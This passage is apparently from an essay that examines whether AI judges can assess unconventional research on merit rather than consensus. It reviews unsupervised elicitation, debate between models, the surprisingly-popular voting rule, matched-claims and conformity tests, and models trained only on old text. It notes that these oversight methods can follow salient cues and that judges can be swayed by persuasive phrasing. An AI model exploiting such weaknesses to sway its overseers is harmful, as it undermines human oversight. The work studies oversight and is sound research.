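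Another experiment comes closer to an independent check. Wen and colleagues had people and models read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guess which the man had written. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answer didn't depend on the raters' opinions. People were right 60% of the time and the model about 80%. If both figures hold on the same pairs, the model was right on at least half of those that people got wrong, so it had learned something that the human labels would not have taught it. But guessing a blogger's gender doesn't require the model to reject an established theory.

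### When something else is easier to notice than truth

Later tests showed that methods of this kind often follow whatever feature stands out most to the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The character's opinion carried no information, but adding it reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

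These methods therefore seem to pick up an opinion about a solution more readily than superficial changes in its wording. They also pick up political leaning. The team used statements from a fact-checking website, whose truth was unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, all but one type of method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

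Methods that learn from unlabelled examples may need a mixture of good and bad ones, but a collection of unconventional claims may contain hardly any that are right. Canavan and colleagues created a similar imbalance with training data in which 99% or 100% of the computer commands were safe. They measured how often a method rated a malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing would give 50%. None of the methods that learned from the unbalanced data got above 75%. A classifier trained on correct labels for a much easier task reached 87% with the larger model, but only 67% with the smaller one.

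The methods also didn't signal when a question had no factual answer. On a mixture of mathematics problems and political value judgements, their confidence was about the same for both. A judge with this fault could be equally sure of its verdicts on a flawed proof and on a proposal that nobody can yet assess.

Combining several methods, or adding some correct labels from easier tasks, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues used fairly small models and did not test every method. They left out the full search that Wen and colleagues used, but tested a similar method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. They also warn more broadly that failures can go unnoticed, because people would most want to use these methods where they have no correct labels, and without labels they cannot tell that a method has followed opinion instead of truth.

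It also has limits to train a judge on easy questions with reliable labels and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without training, and sometimes slightly worse. Settled scientific questions may be similarly easy, because a judge can often answer them by remembering the textbook answer.

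### Letting two models argue

In debate, two models defend different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. An audience member at Leike's talk described doing this informally by getting two physicists to argue about quantum gravity, which the audience member didn't really understand. The hope is that a false claim has a weak point that an opponent can show the judge. If one debater defends the first section's physics paper that divides by zero, the other can point to the line where it does, and the judge needs only enough algebra to check it.

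The best-known experiment, Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Language-model judges reached 76% accuracy after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without one. This is a large improvement, but the judges' main difficulty was that they hadn't seen the text, and the debaters could quote it to them.

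An unconventional paper poses a different problem, since the judge can usually read all of it and still not know whether it is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than having a single model argue for an assigned answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had information the judge lacked. On other tasks, the results were mixed.

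Debate can also reward skill in arguing. Kim and colleagues had one model defend the correct answer and another defend a wrong one, on questions about long texts and difficult science. They varied whether the stronger model, GPT-4o, or the weaker one, GPT-4 Turbo, defended the correct answer. The table shows how often the judge chose correctly.

| Judge | GPT-4o argues for the right answer | GPT-4o argues for a wrong answer |
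|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 57.4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater. The first column fits this conclusion, but in the second the stronger judge did slightly worse. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy was 17 points higher when GPT-4o argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the difference was 7 points. GPT-4o may be more responsive to good arguing, or it may prefer arguments that resemble its own. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the stronger judge and the stronger debater were the same model.

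An imbalance like this could favour the consensus even when both debaters are the same model. A model may have been trained on many polished defences of an accepted theory and perhaps only one paper against it, so it may argue better for the accepted side. None of these experiments tested that. Their correct answers came from a text or an expert's answer key, so the debater arguing for the correct answer never had to persuade a judge that the experts were mistaken.

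In *LLM-judged policy debates* (July 2026), Robin Hanson proposed that debate could help with this kind of deference. He observed that conventional wisdom on many policies conflicts with details that experts know. Language models have learned most of these details too, but they usually give the conventional answer when asked about a policy, and their answers don't reflect the conflict until someone points it out.

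In Hanson's draft procedure, two people agree to debate a policy claim with a language model as judge. All three first write a short statement of their position, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, and the model responds with its own analysis and a revised position. After three such cycles, the model gives a verdict. Suppose it starts 80% in favour of a policy because most commentators support it. A debater could cite three standard findings that undermine the usual argument, and the model would have to explain why the policy is still justified or change its score.

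The idea is attractive because it asks the judge to reason from facts it already accepts. But Hanson reports no test, and he concedes that models often don't change their general view after noticing a conflict. One commenter objected that models are so easy to manipulate that the debate would turn into a search for phrases that sway them. Another disputed his claim that people are less likely to accuse a model than an expert of political bias. Because the procedure would rely on expert results as evidence, it might help a judge who has followed public opinion against the experts, but it offers less to someone who claims the standard findings are wrong.

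### When an answer is more popular than people expect

A judge could also look for signs of error in the pattern of people's opinions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people both what they think the answer is and how they think others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people voted for another.

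For example, suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people say yes. On average, people predict that 75% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual votes | Predicted votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% | −10 points |
| No | 35% | 25% | +10 points |

The surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who think it is Philadelphia tend to assume that nearly everyone agrees with them. People who know it is Harrisburg also know the mistake is common, so they too predict many votes for Philadelphia. If the 65% who say yes predict on average that 82% of people will say yes, and the 35% who say no predict 62%, the overall prediction is 0.65 × 82% + 0.35 × 62%, or 75%, which is higher than the actual 65%.

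The rule's justification compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were, and 65% say so when it isn't. People aren't sure which world they live in, so their average prediction of this share falls between 65% and 90%. A prediction of 75% means they give the wrong world a weight of 40%, since 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 90% = 75%. If they give it any weight, they will predict too many votes for the wrong answer and too few for the right one.

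This rule, unlike the other methods, was designed for cases where the majority is wrong, and its inventors tested it on such cases. They used questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, doctors' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, so most of the errors remained. For most of these questions, some of the voters could also be expected to know the answer. A survey can't find an answer that none of its respondents know, and in 1975 hardly any doctor knew what caused ulcers.

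The rule works especially badly with cranks, who often know they are in the minority. Suppose 4% of a group believe that a perpetual-motion machine works. They predict that 10% will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 1%. The average prediction is about 1.4%, below the actual 4%, so belief in the machine is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it as the right answer. The justification for the rule assumes that people draw reasonable conclusions from different pieces of evidence, which these believers don't.

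Developers could still use the rule to decide which labels to check. In the first section's example, 80 of 100 raters preferred a wrong answer. If the raters had predicted that 88 would prefer it, the right answer would have had 20 supporters instead of the predicted 12, which would be a reason to send the question to an expert or run an experiment. Asking raters for a prediction takes little extra effort, and standard reward models don't use that information.

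Replacing the raters with language models would be harder. If a developer asks the same model 100 times, the answers vary by chance, not because some are based on evidence that the others lack. Using different models might help, but only if some had learned something that the rest had not. A model can probably predict common opinion well, since it has read so much of it. But the rule also needs a separate answer to the question itself, and a model that deduces this answer from what most people say would only repeat its prediction.

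## What test would show that a judge follows merit?

To find out whether any of these methods works, a developer needs a test that a judge can't pass by always siding with the experts or always siding against them. A judge that rejected all 1,000 unconventional claims in the first section would have scored 98%, because only 20 were right. A fairer test would use equal numbers of right and wrong claims, such as 100 that later evidence vindicated and 100 that it refuted, all of which most experts rejected when they first appeared.

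The judge reads each claim with the arguments and evidence of the time, and accepts or rejects it. A deferential judge rejects all 200 and scores 50%. A contrarian judge accepts all 200 and also scores 50%. In the first section's notation,

accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2,

so a judge scores above 50% only if h exceeds f.

A judge that accepts 45 of the vindicated claims and 25 of the refuted ones scores 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67%. This interval excludes 50%, the score expected from guessing, but h − f could still be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.34. With the same score on only 50 claims, the interval would run from 46% to 74%, so the judge might only be guessing.

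A very cautious judge could have some discernment and still score 50%. Suppose it rates every vindicated claim 3 out of 10 and every refuted claim 2, and accepts only claims rated at least 5. It rejects all 200, although its ratings perfectly separate the vindicated claims from the refuted ones. The developer should therefore also pair each vindicated claim with a refuted one and record how often the vindicated claim gets the higher rating.

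Even an excellent judge would get some claims wrong, because some claims that later proved correct had little support at first. For example, a researcher might correctly guess the cause of a disease from three patients. A careful judge would reject that claim, and the test would count the rejection as a mistake.

### Choosing the claims

The two claims in a pair should come from the same field and period and depart equally far from the consensus. Suppose 70 of the 100 vindicated claims were mild departures and the rest were radical, while the refuted claims had the opposite mix. A judge that accepted every mild claim and rejected every radical one would score 70% just by measuring distance from the consensus. To avoid this, the developer could use textbooks and reviews from before the dispute ended to rate how far each claim departed from the consensus, because people who know the outcome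 may remember a vindicated claim as less outlandish than it seemed.

The developer also needs to fix the list of claims, and what counts as vindication, before seeing any of the judge's verdicts. Disputes rarely end cleanly, so the developer can always find a reason to drop a few cases as unclear. A judge that guesses gets about 100 of the 200 right. If the developer then drops 33 of the claims it got wrong, its score rises to about 60%. A mechanical rule for choosing claims leaves less room for this. For example, the developer could include every claim from certain journals that drew at least two published rebuttals within five years.

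It also helps to run the test on judges that plainly have no discernment. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how a sensible-looking test can pass a model that contains no information. Physicists often check a simplified model of a system by asking whether its variables predict their own future. A model that replaces every state with zero passed this check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because zero predicts zero perfectly. When the researchers also checked whether the model kept any information about the original system, it failed every time. A developer could similarly run the matched-claims test on a program that always accepts the claim with the longer text or the more famous author. If the program scores 65%, the claims are badly matched.

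Famous disputes make poor test cases. People remember the outsiders who turned out to be right and forget most of those who were wrong, so a list drawn from memory will contain few suitable refuted claims. Famous discoveries may also have had unusually little evidence behind them at first. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as an example of a discovery made when observations were scarce. As *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises his argument, Newtonian physics faced no decisive empirical crisis when Einstein began. A judge's verdict on such a case is weak evidence of how it would handle a disputed drug trial, which requires interpreting a large amount of data.

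### Changing only what the experts believe

A different test measures conformity directly by giving the judge three versions of the same argument. One adds that most experts accept the conclusion, another adds that most experts reject it, and the third doesn't mention experts. The argument's merit is the same in each, so any difference in the score comes from the statement about expert opinion.

This test doesn't require anyone to know who is right, so a developer can use current disputes. But it can't replace the matched-claims test, because a judge that gives every argument 5 out of 10 would show no conformity even though it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. It also works best on unfamiliar claims. A model trained on thousands of pages about continental drift has already learned what geologists think and may reject a false statement of their view.

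Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, mostly with claims about what people in general prefer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added statements that falsely attributed wrong answers to the majority. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, fell sharply on questions about which answer people prefer. In its written reasoning, the model typically began with an independent assessment, then considered the supposed majority view and gradually changed its standards to fit. On factual questions, reasoning models resisted the false majority claims better than ordinary models did.

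*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, acting as a judge, gave an average score of 5.84 without any such statement. An unfavourable claim about majority opinion lowered the average to 4.28, and an unfavourable appeal to authority lowered it to 5.05. But a favourable claim about the majority also lowered it, to 5.38. Mentioning the majority therefore seems to have lowered scores by about a point on average, and the direction of opinion made a difference of 1.1 points. A test that compared only the unfavourable version with the original would overstate conformity.

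The unfavourable majority claim caused a drop of about 2 points on two reasoning tests and about 1.2 points on tests that depend more on knowledge. The paper suggests that the claim overrides the model's checking of its reasoning more than its memory of facts. If so, conformity would most harm unconventional ideas, because a judge can assess them only by following the argument.

Newer models seem to resist this kind of pressure. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models, five of them from 2026, and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On 439 questions they added a sentence claiming that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. A judge may also change its verdict by chance when it gets the same prompt twice, so they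 calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by the added sentence − share changed by simple repetition.

If the sentence changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the excess is 8 percentage points. The claims about a majority swayed none of the 2026 language models, though fake citations had some effect. Several of the decision models did side with the alleged majority.

This is good news, but an unexplained sentence about what "people" prefer is weak pressure. A model may also have learned to ignore it because similar sentences appear in well-known tests. A statement that specialists examined a proof and rejected it might influence the model more, and would be closer to what a judge of unconventional research encounters.

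### How much should a judge move?

Lukassen and colleagues count any change of verdict beyond chance as a bias, except where they deliberately broke the better answer's reasoning. But a judge can rationally lower its score when it learns that experts reject a claim, because their rejection is evidence of a flaw the judge may have missed. The strength of that evidence depends on what the judge has been able to check. Expert opinion may be the best evidence available to a judge that has seen only an abstract, but it adds no evidence about whether a theorem holds once a proof checker has accepted the proof.

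A developer could estimate the right amount from past disputes. This requires claims that experts accepted as well as claims they rejected, so the 200 minority claims aren't enough. The judge scores each claim without knowing what experts thought. The developer then takes the claims the judge gave about a 50% chance of being true and counts how many turned out to be true. The numbers are hypothetical.

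| Experts' view at the time | Later proved right | Later proved wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accepted the claim | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Most rejected the claim | 60 | 90 | 40% |

For claims like these, a judge's score should fall from 80% to 40% when the stated expert opinion changes from acceptance to rejection, a sixfold change in odds. A judge that goes from 90% to 10% changes its odds by a factor of 81, so it treats expert opinion as much stronger evidence than it has proved to be. A judge that goes only from 55% to 45% gives expert opinion too little weight. The developer would repeat the count for claims with other starting scores, since expert opinion may add more or less information when the judge is already confident.

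Small, reasonable adjustments mostly change verdicts that were already close. If expert rejection divides the odds by 1.5, a claim with a 55% chance of being true falls to about 45% and the verdict flips, while one with a 95% chance falls only to about 93%. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of their tests mainly flipped verdicts the decision models were unsure about. That pattern alone doesn't show that the models moved by the right amount, because an irrelevant cue such as an answer's tone can also tip a close decision.

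### When the judge knows how the dispute ended

The matched-claims test uses old disputes because their outcomes are known, but a modern language model's training data usually includes those outcomes. This hindsight leakage can account for an entire result. If a judge has memorized the outcomes of 20% of the claims and guesses on the rest, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, without assessing any arguments. One check is to show the judge each claim without its supporting argument. If it still scores 60%, it is relying on memory or on how plausible the claim sounds today.

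Asking a model to pretend that it is living in the past doesn't work well, and a judge that imitates the style of a period may still know which theories survived. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen 20 examples of period writing. Some answers to questions about the period included remarks that a fact was "not yet known" in 1914. Fine-tuning a smaller model on period texts improved its style, but experts could still often pick out the genuine passage.

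A developer could instead use claims made after the model's training data ended, as Wolf suggested for testing whether a model asks the right questions about a new discovery. In *InquiTree* (2026), AI research agents did worse on papers from after their cutoff, which suggests that the date matters, though the later papers may also have been harder. Confirming that a model doesn't know a paper is also difficult. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten recent papers and asked what the papers contained. It found no reliable recall but didn't present this as proof. The sample was small. If a model knew a quarter of all such papers, a random ten would include no papers it knew about 6% of the time.

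The larger difficulty with recent claims is that most are unsettled. A developer can record a judge's verdicts on today's disputes and wait for the disputes to be settled. This method rules out leakage completely but may take ten years or more.

### Models that have read only old text

Another solution is to train a model only on text from before the disputes ended. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a well-known test of this kind. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier, because Einstein had by then published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally.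 Zahavy considers that principle the decisive leap, and a model could simply have read about it.

Several teams have built models from old text, all small by current standards. The largest described here, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a training collection of 54 billion tokens (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*).

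Levine and colleagues measured how probable the language model talkie rated descriptions of historical events, as an early way to study how well it anticipates the future. Luo and colleagues adapted the measurement to check whether later text had leaked into the training data of models meant to learn only from old text. The models rated events after their cutoff as less probable, as expected if nothing had leaked. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, found that this check can mislead, because the ratings for events after 1840 fell just as much in a model whose training data contained the history used for the test.

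Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models to explain events. They used 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could explain and date correctly, and had the same model grade the answers. In the table, an answer counts as recall if it gave correct information beyond what the question stated, even without the right year. The last column shows accuracy on difficult school science questions for versions of the models without conversational training. Guessing would score about 25%.

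| Model | Text ends | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |

Little later text seems to have leaked into the training data, but models that recall little of their training text will also recall little of what leaked. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as well as others, its training text may have covered about 3% of the later events (0.6/20.3). Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had dated by their first issue. Talkie can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany afterwards.

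Leakage can begin before the model is trained. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, point out that the program that splits text into tokens learns its vocabulary from a collection of documents. If the collection includes later documents, a term that became important only later may get its own token. They trained a new vocabulary and a new model for each year from 2013 to 2025. The models turn papers and patents into lists of numbers rather than written answers, so a developer would have to add a classifier to make one a judge. The models would still allow tests on recent disputes, where much more text is available than for 1913.

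The low science scores are a more serious limit than leakage, because a model that barely beats guessing on school questions is unlikely to follow a dispute between physicists. Some of the weakness comes from the wording of modern tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday common-sense questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%. A modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54% but was still well ahead. Poor transcription of scanned pages also wastes scarce text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

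Teaching such a model to converse introduces modern influence again. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during preference training, and an earlier version of talkie answered in lists after this training. Such influence matters more for a judge than for a conversation partner, because a modern model's preferences may include today's idea of a good theory. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use old-text models as the judges. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring nearly every word of a training answer to come from a single historical passage, but they still used modern models to write some of the questions and select examples.

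### Inventing a theory and choosing between theories

These projects mostly aim at invention. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter or the Turing machine. Michael Hla's GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model, has gone furthest in this direction. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla describes using reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including radioactive decay, the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal) and blackbody radiation (the glow of hot objects). The last two led physicists to quantum theory. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and Hla calls it an earlier milestone.

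The score is hard to interpret as evidence of discovery. In notes on a later model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla writes that the standard GPT-1900 base includes some text from after 1900, and the version that scored 0.58 appears to start from that base. The choice of observations also gives away part of the answer. Physicists in 1900 faced many unexplained results and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories, whereas the model received a selection of results that did overturn them.

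A test of judgement would suit small models better than Hassabis's test, which requires a model to invent relativity. A model that comes close scores zero, the same as one that gets nowhere, so a developer learns little from the score. A model that fails Hassabis's test might still do slightly better than chance at choosing between two existing theories in each of 100 disputes, and a developer could see whether a change in training helped.

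*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports the closest published experiment. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of rival accounts from five episodes and asked which was the "reinterpretation", meaning the one that changed how to understand the problem. Three episodes were historical, including Einstein's account of moving bodies against Lorentz's ether, and quasicrystals (solids whose atoms follow a pattern that never repeats) against Linus Pauling's more conventional explanation. The researchers constructed the other two. They asked about each episode 12 times with the usual terms, and again with every name and symbol replaced.

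| Episode | Usual terms | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or Pauling's account | 100% | 50% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling the answers rather than judging. But accuracy also fell on the constructed episodes, which no history book describes, and this complicates that conclusion. Replacing familiar words with arbitrary symbols may have made the arguments harder to follow. Einstein's case has the opposite problem, since the model could recognise relativity from its algebra whatever the terms are called. This also casts doubt on tests such as the one in *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, which removes the technical terms from landmark discoveries and asks models to find the solutions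 again. Even a model that picks out the reinterpretation hasn't necessarily picked the right theory, because a reinterpretation can be wrong.

A developer could test a model trained only on old text without disguising the ideas. Hla has also trained a model on text from before 1905, which, according to *GPT-1905* by mhla, has learned Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. A developer could give it Lorentz's paper of 1904 and Einstein's of 1905 without their names and ask which theory will hold up better. The result may depend on how the developer gets the answer. In Underwood, Qiu and colleagues' *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930, models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probabilities they assigned to answers, but commercial models did better when the models had to write answers freely.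 Comparing probabilities may therefore suit a small old-text model better, but the model would probably assign a higher probability to the conclusion more familiar to writers of its time, so this method could bring back the deference that the test is meant to detect.
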